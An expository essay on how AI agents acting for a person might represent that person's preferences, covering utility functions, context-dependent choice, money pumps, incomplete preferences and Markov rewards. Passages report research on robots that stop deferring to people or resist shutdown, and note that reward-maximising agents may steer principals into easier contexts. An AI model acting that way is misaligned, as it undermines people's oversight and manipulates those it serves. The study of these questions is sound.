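# Utility functions and context-specific judgement in AI agents that act for a person

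## Two ways to represent what a person wants

An AI agent is a software system that takes actions, such as booking a flight or giving a phone number to a shop. Most current agents run on a large language model connected to outside tools. When such a system acts for someone, economists call the person the principal and the system the agent, as they would a client and a broker. The agent makes choices that the principal may never look at, so it needs some account of what the principal wants. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, represents the agent's behaviour as a policy π(a | s, h, p). The agent picks an action a given the state of the world s, its own working memory h and a representation p of the user's preferences. In practice p may be a set of numerical rewards, a learned vector or a paragraph of plain English.

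People disagree about how an agent should represent what a person wants. One approach, from economics, is to give the agent a utility function, a single rule for scoring outcomes that it applies in every situation. The other is to have the agent judge each situation by what matters in it.

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) imagine a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent buys a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover. It followed the instruction exactly, but the instruction left out how much the traveller minds waiting.

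### Scoring outcomes and judging situations

A scalar utility function u gives every possible outcome x one number, higher for outcomes the principal likes more. Actions often have uncertain results (a tight connection can fail), so the agent weights each number by its probability and takes the action with the highest total:

choose the action a that maximises Σ p(x | a) · u(x)

That total is the expected utility of the action. Any two options can be compared, since one scores higher or they tie. The trade-offs in u, such as the one between money and time, apply to every decision the agent makes. Decision theorists have proved that such a function describes anyone whose preferences satisfy certain consistency axioms, which accounts for much of its appeal. The function is also compact. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise the approach in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, but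 concede that a bare list of someone's comparisons would take up far more space and offer little guidance in a new situation.

Context-specific judgement can be represented by what choice theory calls a choice function, which takes a menu (the set of options on offer) and returns the option chosen. *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (Dietrich and List, 2016) gives the example of someone who picks the apple from an apple, a banana and a coconut, but picks the banana when only the apple and the banana are there. No fixed ranking of the three fruits produces both choices. *Learning Context-Dependent Choice Functions* (2019) formally defines choice as context-dependent if two options, x and y, appear together in two menus, and the person takes x and leaves y in one but takes y and leaves x in the other.

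Some reversals of this sort are sensible. Dietrich and List discuss a dinner guest who, out of politeness, never takes the largest slice of cake and so takes the second largest. Whether the guest should take a particular slice therefore depends on which others are on the tray. They also describe a professor who votes for a university reform if the dean and president followed the proper procedures, and against the same reform if they did not. The professor has the same options in both cases, so the vote depends on something other than the options available.

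A general choice rule therefore needs two inputs. Salant and Rubinstein (2008) write it as c(A, f), where A is the menu of options and f is another observable feature of the occasion. Context-specific judgement is a rule of this form in which f stands broadly for the situation and the choices need not all follow from one fixed set of trade-offs.

Salant and Rubinstein caution that their f covers only things that sway people but have no bearing on which option is better, such as the order of names on a ballot or the option a retailer marks as the default. Other facts that accompany a choice do affect which option is better. A matchmaker, for example, should choose a different man for a different woman. The distinction matters for an agent because if it reproduces every shift in its principal's choices, it will also reproduce the influence of the retailer's default.

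### A traveller with two values of time

Suppose flight A costs $300 and takes 5 hours, while flight B costs $180 and takes 12 hours. If an hour is worth w dollars to the traveller, the full cost of a flight is its price plus w times its length. Flight A costs $120 more and saves 7 hours, so it is the better choice when w is above 120/7, or about $17 an hour. This traveller values an hour at $40 on work trips and $10 on holidays, and takes equal numbers of each.

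| Value of an hour | Full cost of A | Full cost of B | Better flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 (work) | $500 | $660 | A, by $160 |
| $10 (holiday) | $350 | $300 | B, by $50 |
| $25 (average) | $425 | $480 | A, by $55 |

An agent that uses the average books A every time, which wastes $50 on every holiday by the traveller's own valuation. If the agent had to book the same flight for every trip, A would be the right choice, because always booking B would lose $160 on each work trip. But no single value of w gets both kinds of trip right. Pooling more of the traveller's past bookings would only give a more precise estimate of an average that doesn't match the traveller's preferences on either kind of trip.

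Government economists face the same difficulty when they put a price on delays. The FAA's *Treatment of Time*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 guide to economic values, values an hour of air travel at $63.20 for business trips and $36.10 for personal trips, in 2015 dollars. It also gives a pooled figure of $47.10 for analysts who cannot tell the two apart. Paying $350 more for a ticket that saves seven hours works out at $50 an hour. That is worthwhile at the business figure but not at the personal or pooled figure, so the pooled figure gives the wrong answer for a business traveller. These figures are population averages for costing regulations and do not describe any one person. An analyst may not be able to tell why people are flying, but an agent with access to its principal's calendar often can.

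A defender of utility functions can reply that the purpose of the trip should be part of the outcome. A function u(price, hours, purpose) still assigns one number to each outcome, and an agent using it books both trips correctly. Dietrich and List note that the professor's votes need the same change, with features of the context built into the options. This works only if someone knows which features to include, which is easy for flights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list travel planning, along with buying groceries and solving maths homework, among the narrow settings where people usually know how to weigh one thing against another and a scalar score is reasonable. It is still an open question how much context a representation must include once the agent's work extends beyond such settings, and whether anyone can list that context in advance.

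### Forms in between

Several designs sit between one fixed formula and unrestricted judgement. Context-conditional utility uses numerical weights that depend on the situation, so w is 40 for work and 10 for holidays. Salant and Rubinstein describe the general case, in which each frame f has its own complete ordering of the options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write it as a reward R(s, c), where c is the context. They warn that an agent adding up such rewards over time gains by moving its principal into contexts with higher rewards, for example by persuading them to make requests that are easier to satisfy.

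Another design applies hard constraints before any scoring. The agent rules out every flight that lands after the meeting starts, then picks the cheapest of the rest. Manzini, Mariotti and Tyson (2013) formalise this as maximising g(x) subject to f(x) ≥ θ(A), where f is now a screening score and the threshold θ can change with the menu A.

An agent can also hold a probability distribution over several utility functions. If it gives w = 40 and w = 10 equal probability and has no other information, it books flight A, as it would using the average of 25. But the distribution also lets it calculate the value of asking about the purpose of the trip, which an agent that stores only the average can't do. Knowing the purpose would save $50 on half of all trips, or $25 a trip on average, so a short question is worth asking unless the annoyance to the traveller outweighs that $25.

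The principal can also write instructions in ordinary language ("save money on holidays, get me there fast for work") and leave a language model to interpret them case by case. *SimGuide* (Shah, 2026) tested how much structure a profile of such instructions needs, using 47 planning tasks for 9 synthetic users. The profiles consisted of 28 labelled blocks of context, some of which could conflict. Agents given the blocks and an instruction for settling conflicts scored 0.144 to 0.210 higher on the benchmark's measure of adherence to preferences, depending on the model, than agents that looked up the same user's past decisions. Removing the instruction about conflicts lowered the score by up to 0.209, about as much as the whole advantage. Shah designed the tasks to make the right plan depend on context, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real users.

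A preference stored without its context can also do harm, because an assistant may let it affect unrelated decisions. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested assistants on twenty scenarios in which the right answer depends on the user's own priorities, such as choosing between term and whole life insurance. With neutral material in memory, the assistants picked an option without explaining the trade-off in 0–3% of answers. With a preference for short answers in memory, a Gemini model did so in 38% of answers and a DeepSeek model in 33%, while another model, Luna, stayed at 3%.

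### Three tests of success

Researchers use at least three tests of whether a representation captures a person's aims, and the answer depends on the test. They may check whether the agent predicts the choices the person would have made, whether it produces results the person prefers when shown them, or whether it matches what the person endorses on reflection.

The easiest thing to measure is how well an agent predicts a person's choices. Ellis and Huang had people choose between pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an agent. They gave one agent the choices and another the instructions, and measured the share of each person's later choices that each agent predicted correctly, which they call the match rate. The first agent used what economists have long called revealed preferences, which are what people's choices show, and the second used stated preferences, which are what people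 say they want. Statements can in principle be as precise as the person likes, but they are hard to write. Choices avoid that difficulty, though a limited number of them is rarely enough to determine a preference. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, adds that choices give reliable information only about situations people have actually faced, which excludes most emergencies.

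What people say they want often differs from what they choose, but this gap does not prove that their preferences depend on context. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed data from 1,396 people who had said how much they cared about seven qualities in an AI system's answers, such as factuality and creativity, and had then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. People who said they cared more about a quality favoured answers from models that other participants perceived as strong on it, but they did not favour answers that scored higher on a text-based measure of the same quality. Context dependence could explain this weak link. Chen and colleagues also consider that people may lack insight into their own judgements, that the measures may miss what people mean by the words, and that averaging may distort the comparison. These three explanations would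 not count against a fixed utility function.

Even a perfect match rate doesn't show that an agent ranks options as the person does. In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) model an agent that may misread the menu, as when someone asks for a paper from the economics literature and gets one from a political science journal. They prove that several preference rankings can fit the same set of recommendations, so a difference between the agent's ranking and the person's may appear only on a new menu.

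Showing people the result reveals preferences they never thought to mention. The traveller bound for Washington would reject the long layover on sight, even though the itinerary followed the instruction. But immediate reactions have weaknesses too. In Chen and colleagues' data, ratings were associated with length, formatting and refusal language at least as strongly as with the text measures of the qualities people had been asked about.

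Acting on what a person would want on reflection is a higher standard than matching their choices. Gabriel separates revealed preferences from the preferences a person would have if rational and informed, and says the two can differ because people act in ignorance, suffer from addiction, discount the future steeply, or have learned to expect little and so ask for little. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that a click on a link may neither benefit the person nor reflect their values. In *Principle of Revealed Preference*, Rubinstein and Salant describe an extreme case, a person who has a clear idea of what makes them happy but consistently behaves in ways that minimise their happiness. A utility function fits this person's choices perfectly, but an agent that matched those choices 100% of the time would make them as unhappy as possible.

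Endorsement on reflection is much harder to measure. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines it as the degree to which a person, judging by their later preferences, still supports the course of events and would not prefer a readily available revision. The answer can therefore depend on when the person is asked. According to *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), people form preferences in new contexts through reflection and rarely have them beforehand, so asking may help create the answer.

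The tests can give different answers even for the two flights. A holidaymaker might always sort by price and book the 12-hour flight out of habit. An agent trained to predict that person books B. When the same person sees the two itineraries side by side, with arrival times, they pick A. A month later, looking at the bill, they decide they wouldn't have minded spending seven hours with a book and wish they had kept the $120. All three judgements are sincere, but the habitual booking and the later regret imply a w below about $17 an hour, while the side-by-side choice implies a w above it.

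## What the theorems about utility functions prove

The axioms behind utility functions come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who set them out in the 1940s. They apply to lotteries, meaning options whose possible results have known probabilities. A flight connection that works 80% of the time is a lottery, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with only one result. In the usual notation, X ≿ Y means that the person likes X at least as much as Y. If the reverse does not hold, they strictly prefer X (written X ≻ Y). If both hold, they are indifferent. There are four axioms:

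- Completeness: for any X and Y, either X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X. The person can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1−p)Z ≻ pY + (1−p)Z, for any lottery Z and any probability p between 0 and 1. Mixing the same third option into both sides leaves the preference unchanged.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then some mix of X and Z is better than Y and some other mix is worse. Nothing is so bad that the person would refuse even the tiniest risk of it for a gain.

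*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) states that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

### Where the numbers come from

Suppose a traveller can arrive tonight, tomorrow morning, tomorrow evening or not at all. We assign a utility of 1 to the best outcome, arriving tonight, and 0 to the worst, not arriving. To find the utility of arriving tomorrow morning, we offer the traveller a choice between that outcome for certain and a gamble that gives arrival tonight with probability p and no arrival otherwise. The traveller takes the gamble when p is close to 1 and refuses it when p is close to 0. The axioms guarantee a value of p in between at which the traveller is indifferent. If that value is 0.9, the utility of arriving tomorrow morning is 0.9.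 Suppose the same procedure gives 0.6 for tomorrow evening.

An agent can now compare options the traveller has never considered. A standby ticket gives a 70% chance of arriving tonight and a 30% chance of arriving tomorrow evening, so its expected utility is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88. A confirmed seat for tomorrow morning has a utility of 0.90, which is slightly higher.

Independence justifies the multiplication. The traveller is indifferent between arriving tomorrow evening and a gamble with a 60% chance of arriving tonight, so the agent can replace the evening arrival in the standby ticket with that gamble. The ticket then amounts to an 88% chance of arriving tonight and a 12% chance of no trip, while the confirmed seat amounts to a 90% chance of arriving tonight. Every option reduces in this way to some chance of the best outcome, and the traveller prefers the higher chance.

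The values 0 and 1 are arbitrary, as with the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change any of the choices. One person's 0.9 therefore can't be compared with another's.

The theorem applies to anyone who satisfies the axioms, but it does not show that a given principal does. The traveller, for example, might accept the gamble whenever p is above 0.95, refuse it whenever p is below 0.8, and have no settled view in between. In that case, an agent that records 0.875 as the threshold has invented a preference. Many people also violate independence in experiments with simple gambles. The axioms do not restrict what a person wants, either. Someone who hopes to miss every flight can satisfy all four, and so can an agent that maximises something its principal dislikes.

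### How a cycle of preferences loses money

Defenders of utility functions need a separate argument that people or agents ought to satisfy the axioms before they can use the theorem to give advice about building agents. The usual argument is the money pump, a series of trades that leaves someone paying for what they could have kept for free.

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) describes an academic in 1955 who has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. The academic would prefer an assistant professorship at $6,000, because it pays much more. They would prefer an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant post, because it has more prestige for slightly less money, and they prefer the full professorship to the associate post for the same reason. The dean charges $20 for each of three swaps, from full to assistant, from assistant to associate, and from associate back to full.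 The academic now has the original offer and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the swaps.

The post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that the victim treats each choice as if it were the last. Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats the simple pump. Suppose the dean announces all three swaps in advance and charges only for the final one. The academic can see that taking the associate professorship would lead to paying to return to the full professorship. They prefer the assistant professorship to that result, so they keep it and pay nothing.

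But a different order of offers takes money even from someone who looks ahead. In the Upfront Money Pump of *Money-Pump Arguments*, the academic is first offered the chance to pay $20 to keep the full professorship, with no further offers. If they decline, they can take the associate post. If they decline again, they choose between the assistant post and the full professorship at no charge. Working backwards, they would choose the assistant post at the last step, so they would take the associate post at the second step to avoid it. Their first choice is therefore, in effect, between the associate post and the full professorship less $20. They prefer the professorship even at that price, so they pay $20 for a post they could have kept for free by declining every offer.

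This is a strong argument against cycles, but the transitivity axiom excludes more than cycles. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out that the classic pump doesn't work against other failures of transitivity. Gustafsson's example is a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but who can tell one from three and prefers three. The drinker is indifferent within each neighbouring pair, so there is no loop of strict preferences to exploit. Gustafsson creates a loop by making two of the three options slightly worse and assuming that such a change always breaks a tie. He acknowledges that this assumption is a special case of transitivity, but answers that people whose ties survive such changes are vulnerable to the pump he uses against incomplete preferences. His argument for transitivity therefore relies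 on completeness, as does his argument for independence.

### Trading between options the person cannot rank

A principal is visiting another city and could stay in a hotel (A) or with an old friend (B). They can't say which they would prefer. They would prefer the same hotel with free breakfast (A+) to A, but they still can't say whether they would prefer A+ or B. In symbols, A+ ≻ A, while B is unranked against both.

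This differs from indifference. Thornley's test is to improve one option slightly. Someone indifferent between two pots containing ten dollars each will prefer either pot once it contains eleven. Someone who can't decide between a Fabergé egg and their lost wedding album may still be unable to decide when a dollar is added to the egg. Making them choose wouldn't prove that they have a preference, because they might choose arbitrarily.

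The pump for such preferences has two steps. The agent holds a booking for A+ and gets an offer to swap it for B. The principal doesn't prefer A+ to B, so the agent may accept. It may then also accept an offer to swap B for A. The principal ends up in the hotel without breakfast, although the agent had already booked the same hotel with breakfast.

The agent doesn't have to make both trades, so this pump is weaker than the one against cycles. Gustafsson strengthens it with a principle of caution, under which the agent should accept an offer if declining could lead to something worse than the offer and could not lead to anything better. Suppose that fees of up to $20 don't help the principal rank the hotel against the friend. Suppose also that the agent starts with the hotel booking and knows it will receive these offers in order.

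| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent declines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hotel, with a $10 fee | Offer 2 |
| 2 | Hotel, with a $20 fee | Offer 3 |
| 3 | Friend's house, no fee | Offer 4 |
| 4 | Friend's house, with a $10 fee | Hotel, no fee |

The agent could accept or decline offer 4, since the two results are unranked. Declining offer 3 could lead to the friend's house with a fee, which is worse than the friend's house without one, and could not lead to anything the principal prefers, so the cautious agent accepts offer 3. Offer 2 is then a choice between the hotel with a $20 fee and the friend's house, and again the agent could accept or decline. Declining offer 1 could therefore cost $20 instead of $10 and could not lead to a better result, so the agent accepts it and pays $10 for a hotel room that it could have kept for free.

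Thornley replies that the agent can follow a policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent with this policy can safely decline offer 1. Because it has refused to pay $10 for the hotel, it will not pay $20 at offer 2. If it declines the friend's house at offer 3, it will not pay $10 for it at offer 4. It therefore ends up in the hotel or at the friend's house without paying a fee.

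Thornley also argues that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming and it can reason backwards. Suppose the agent has turned down X and now faces Y and Z. If Y is worse than X, the policy requires it to take Z. This goes against its preferences only if Z is worse than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z is also worse than X, and an agent that could see ahead would not have turned down X for two worse options.

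Gustafsson objects to a policy much like this one, under which a person who has made a plan sticks to it unless they prefer to deviate. He agrees that the policy would block his argument if rationality required it, but he denies that rationality does. By offer 4, the free stay with the friend is no longer available. In Gustafsson's view, having declined it earlier is a sunk cost and gives no reason to avoid paying $10 for the friend's house now, since the principal doesn't rank that below the hotel.

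This objection seems weak when an agent acts for a person. The principal cares whether they paid a needless fee, and a designer can prevent the fee by having the agent keep a list of the offers it declined. Thornley makes the related point that Gustafsson is defending requirements of rationality, whereas arguments about AI depend on a claim about how advanced systems will in fact behave.

The policy still has practical drawbacks. The list of declined offers must survive between sessions, and every agent working on the same trip needs access to it. If the agent gives up A+ for B and the friend then falls ill, the plain hotel may be the only bed left, but the policy, read literally, would forbid booking it. A working system would need an exception for such cases, which Thornley's proof excludes by assuming that the agent knows its future options.

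### What the dispute about coherence settles

Thornley was answering a claim made in a long series of papers and posts on AI safety. The claim is that any agent whose choices don't maximise expected utility will, in some situations, pursue a strategy that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Thornley traces the claim to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro. Eliezer Yudkowsky defended it in the essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, arguing that many different theorems point to the same mathematical structure.

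Thornley examined the theorems usually cited for the claim and found that none of them proves it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem has no premise or conclusion about losing strategies. The Dutch book theorems do concern sure losses, but they restrict only a person's degrees of belief, not their preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that a policy avoids being dominated only if it maximises expected utility under some assignment of probabilities, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

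Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied with a short theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for switching between any two states of the world, and no loop of switches loses it money. Then if it would pay to move from the first state to the second and from the second to the third, it would not pay to move from the third to the first. Shah conceded that this setup includes completeness, because the agent has a price for every switch. He thought Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem was odd and that others had already made the underlying criticism, but the two agreed on the mathematics.

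Completeness is therefore an assumption about the principal that a designer has to check. Even if a money pump worked against incomplete preferences, it would not show which way to complete them. An agent would be equally safe from exploitation whether it ranked the hotel above the friend or the friend above the hotel, and the principal would still have no view.

### Several utility functions at once

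An agent can represent missing preferences without giving up utility functions. *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) develops a version of expected utility theory that drops the completeness axiom, which Aumann considered perhaps the most questionable of the theory's axioms. A single function can still respect every preference the person has, but it also orders pairs that the person leaves unranked. Aumann (1964) corrected one of the paper's theorems, which was false as stated but true when finitely many linear functions define the preferences.

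Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, represent the gaps directly by using a set U of utility functions:

X ≿ Y if and only if the expected value of u(X) is at least that of u(Y), for every u in U

If the utility functions in the set disagree about two options, the person has no ranking between them. Dubra and colleagues prove that such a set exists whenever preferences satisfy the standard axioms other than completeness and the range of outcomes meets a technical condition, which any finite list does. They take probabilities as given. Nau's *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* allows the person's beliefs to be incomplete too. With a further axiom, the result is a set of pairs, each consisting of a probability distribution and a utility function. For example, a traveller might be unsure both how likely a delay is and how much it would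 matter.

A traveller is planning a trip that combines a conference with a few days of holiday, and can't decide whether to value an hour at $10 or $40. The agent has found two flights in addition to A and B from the earlier example.

| Flight | Price | Hours | Full cost at $10 an hour | Full cost at $40 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $300 | 5 | $350 | $500 |
| B | $180 | 12 | $300 | $660 |
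| C | $220 | 9 | $310 | $580 |
| D | $320 | 6 | $380 | $560 |

Flight D costs more than A on both valuations, so the agent can discard it without asking anyone. A and B are unranked. A $10 discount on A leaves them unranked, but a discount of more than $50 would make A better than B on both valuations.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes two rules for drawing up a shortlist. One keeps every option that no other option beats on all the functions, which leaves A, B and C. The other keeps only options that come first on at least one function, which leaves A and B. The second rule discards the compromise, flight C, even though C is best for someone who values an hour at between about $13 and $20. An agent should therefore be careful about using only the two extreme functions if the traveller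 might value an hour at something in between.

The agent still has to book a flight, and it could choose the one with the smallest maximum regret. A costs at most $50 more than the best alternative, C at most $80 and B at most $160, so this rule selects A. The comparison works because both utility functions are in dollars. Utility functions generally have no common unit, so the agent would have to assume one.

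The agent could also ask the traveller whether saving seven hours is worth $120 on this trip. If the only candidate values for an hour are $10 and $40, a yes or no is enough to determine which applies. The traveller may not know, and then more questions of the same kind are unlikely to help. The agent can instead show the shortlist and let them pick, without treating the pick as evidence of what an hour is worth to them.

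### Learning from forced choices

Benavoli and colleagues show what can go wrong when an agent does treat such picks as evidence. In their model, a robot tries to maximise a person's utility, which it estimates from their past choices. The robot can make a change at once, leave things as they are, or defer to the person, who accepts or rejects the change.

Suppose a robot can rebook a traveller's trip, and the change is equally likely to leave the traveller $60 better off or $40 worse off. Rebooking without asking is worth $10 on average. Deferring to a traveller who always judges correctly is worth $30 on average, because they accept only the good rebooking. But if the robot is certain the change is worth $60 and believes the traveller answers wrongly 10% of the time, deferring is worth only $54, so the robot rebooks without asking. Benavoli and colleagues prove more generally that an uncertain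 robot always does best by deferring to a rational person, and that a robot with no uncertainty never does best by deferring to a person who makes errors. In 1,000 simulated problems with 30 noisy comparisons each, a robot that kept only a single best estimate of the person's utility never deferred.

Forced choices can make a rational person look error-prone. Suppose someone has two utility functions and must choose between options they can't rank. Benavoli and colleagues assume that the person takes a weighted average of the two functions, with a weight that varies a little from one occasion to the next. If x beats y by Δ₁ on the first function and by Δ₂ on the second, the probability of choosing x is approximately

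Φ( (tΔ₁ + (1−t)Δ₂) / (τ|Δ₁ − Δ₂|) )

where t is the average weight on the first function, τ measures how much the weight varies, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the score into a probability. The denominator acts as noise, and it is largest when the functions pull in opposite directions. For flights A and B, the differences are $160 in favour of A and $50 in favour of B, so |Δ₁ − Δ₂| is 210. For A and D, which both functions rank the same way, it is 30. The traveller's choices between A and B may flip from day to day, but they will never choose D over A, whatever the weight.

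A robot that assumes a single utility function will interpret those flips as mistakes. If it also ignores its own uncertainty, it will stop consulting the person. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say they can't compare two options, and learning several utility functions from their answers. They prove that deferring to a rational person is then never worse than the alternatives on every function.

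That guarantee is weaker than the one for a single function, where deferring to a rational person was always the best choice for an uncertain robot. The claim in the title that safety "requires" incomplete preferences also depends on the model. A robot with one utility function, if properly uncertain about it, can still sometimes do best by deferring to an error-prone person. Learning several functions is also harder. The demonstration used 100 choices to recover two functions, with each option described by a single number, and real trips have many more features.

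The paper also considers a robot that should shut down when told to and keep working otherwise. Benavoli and colleagues prove that when the value of shutting down is added to the value of the task, the robot can meet both requirements only if the value of shutting down depends on the instruction. A fixed bonus for obeying is not enough for a robot with many tasks, because the tasks' combined value can exceed the bonus. Benavoli and colleagues therefore give the instruction absolute priority, which violates continuity. They also warn that if the training data omits the instruction and people wanted the robot to shut down in most of the recorded cases, the robot will learn to prefer shutting down even when people want it to continue.

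## Whether a single number can express aims that depend on context

At a party, a tray of fruit holds several pears and one apple. A guest who likes apples best takes a pear, because it would be impolite to take the last apple. If the tray held two apples, the guest would take one. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued from cases like this that nobody can tell whether a person's choices are consistent without knowing something about the person's objectives, values or norms.

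The guest breaks Chernoff's condition, one of the weakest consistency rules in choice theory. Under this rule, someone who picks x over y from a small menu does not pick y over x when more options are added. The guest picks a pear over an apple from the smaller tray and an apple over a pear from the larger one. A utility function that gives one number to "pear" and another to "apple" can't produce both choices.

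A utility function can represent some reversals of this kind. *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) describes a restaurant customer who is offered steak or fish and orders fish. The waiter then mentions that frogs' legs and fried snails are also available, and the customer switches to steak. In the customer's experience, only good restaurants serve those dishes, and a mediocre one would ruin a steak.

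Suppose this customer assigns a utility of 10 to a good steak, 6 to the fish and 0 to a ruined steak. If there is a 40% chance that the kitchen can cook steak, ordering it has an expected utility of 4, so the fish is better. If the news about the frogs' legs raises that chance to 80%, the expected utility rises to 8 and the steak is better. Only the customer's beliefs have changed, so an agent with a fixed utility function can make both choices. The party guest's case is different because a second apple on the tray makes it polite to take one without giving the guest any new information about apples.

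### Describing outcomes more finely

Many philosophers, including John Broome, answer this case in the same way as the work and holiday flights, by treating "taking the last apple" and "taking an apple and leaving another" as different outcomes. If taking the last apple is worth 3, taking a pear 5, and taking an apple and leaving another 8, then the guest maximises a single utility function on both trays.

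It is hard to know how much context to include in the description of an outcome. If the description includes the whole menu, "an apple from a tray with one apple and ten pears" and "an apple from a tray with two apples and ten pears" are different outcomes. Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that breaking a consistency condition then becomes a "logical impossibility", because no option ever appears on two menus. Any record of choices, even one produced by tossing a coin, fits a utility function that gives 1 to whatever the person took from each menu and 0 to everything they left. The function also has no values for a tray that nobody has offered yet, so it is useless to an agent facing a new decision.

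The psychologist Amos Tversky made this complaint in 1975, writing that without limits on how people may describe outcomes, the theory is empty both as a description of behaviour and as a guide to it. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) quotes the passage.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, accepts that any behaviour can be made to fit expected utility theory and thinks the theory should allow this. In his view, philosophers use it as a general account of how to pursue any goals, and someone could have the goal of displaying exactly the behaviour in question. Economists need a narrower theory because they want to predict what people will buy. Schwarz therefore considers the dispute largely verbal. It has practical consequences for an agent's designer, because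 the agent has to work out what its principal would want in new situations. Schwarz's argument guarantees that some utility function fits the principal, but the designer can't use the argument to find one that extends to new cases.

### Limits on redescription

Baccelli and Mongin review three proposals for limiting redescription. Broome treats two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. In a proposal drawn from James Dreier's work, the test is whether the person actually prefers one. In another, drawn from Philip Pettit's work, the test is whether the outcomes differ in some property that the person wants or wants to avoid.

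The choice between these limits affects what an agent does. Suppose a traveller tends to book whichever flight a website marks as "recommended", though the mark carries no information. Under Broome's limit, the marked and unmarked flights are the same outcome because there is no good reason to prefer one, so the agent should ignore the mark. Under Dreier's limit, they are different outcomes if the traveller really does prefer marked flights, and the agent should keep booking them.

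Each limit has problems. Dreier objected to Broome's limit because an observer can always supply a good reason that the person didn't have. The guest, for example, might have left the last apple because they didn't see it. Dreier's own limit requires evidence about what the person prefers, and he suggests asking them. Baccelli and Mongin think this works for simple cases like the fruit but may fail for complicated gambles, where people may not understand the distinction the theorist has drawn. Schwarz also rejects Broome's limit, because someone who irrationally prefers x to y, and chooses x, is acting in line with their desires. Schwarz would therefore give x the higher utility and criticise the desire.

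Besides a rule about descriptions, Baccelli and Mongin also want a developed theory of the feature that someone has added. They consider a model of social norms by Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura, in which a norm first removes the forbidden options from the menu and the person then chooses from the rest by a fixed ranking. The norm removes the last apple from the first tray and nothing from the second. Unlike a list of past menus, this model predicts choices from new trays.

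Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that no one in the model can ever break a norm. A guest who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years might take the last mango, though they would leave the last pear. A numerical penalty handles this better. Suppose an apple is worth 8 points, a pear 5 and a mango 12, and taking the last fruit of its kind subtracts 5. The last apple is then worth 3, so the guest takes a pear instead, but the last mango is worth 7, so the guest takes it over a pear. Adding one feature, "last of its kind", is enough for every tray, which is a good argument for redescription.

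It is harder to know when a feature is missing from the description of the options. Bhattacharyya and colleagues note that a reversal in someone's choices counts against the joint assumption that the person chooses consistently and that the observer has described the options as the person sees them. The choices alone don't show which part is false. An agent that notices a reversal may therefore need to ask its principal about it before treating it as a mistake.

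### Rewards that depend only on the present

The same dispute has arisen in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the "reward hypothesis", that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a single reward signal. Researchers usually work with a Markov reward, which depends on the present state, the action taken there and sometimes the next state, but not on how the agent reached the present state.

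In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks a Markov reward function can express. One kind of task they consider is a set of acceptable policies, where a policy is a rule that gives one action for each state. A reward function expresses the task if every acceptable policy earns more than every unacceptable one. In one of their examples, there are two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that take a different action in each state. No Markov reward function can express this task.

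For example, an agent orders either fish or pasta for its principal's dinner on Monday and again on Tuesday. The days are the states, and ordering each dish is an action. The principal doesn't mind which dish comes first but doesn't want the same one twice. On Monday the reward is *a* for fish and *b* for pasta, and on Tuesday it is *c* for fish and *d* for pasta.

| Monday | Tuesday | Total reward | Acceptable |
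|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | Pasta | a + d | Yes |
| Pasta | Fish | b + c | Yes |
| Fish | Fish | a + c | No |
| Pasta | Pasta | b + d | No |

The totals for the two acceptable plans add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the totals for the two unacceptable plans. If both acceptable plans earned more than both unacceptable ones, the first sum would be larger than the second, so no choice of the four numbers can make both acceptable plans earn more. Discounting Tuesday's reward doesn't help, because it multiplies c and d by the same factor.

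The agent can solve the problem by remembering Monday's dinner. If the state on Tuesday is "Tuesday, after fish" or "Tuesday, after pasta", a reward of 1 for ordering something different is enough. This is the same change as describing the apple as the last one. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares several ways of stating a goal and reaches a similar result. A Markov reward cannot rank the two mixed plans equally and above the two repetitive ones, but a reward machine can, because it keeps a small record of what has happened and changes the rewards accordingly.

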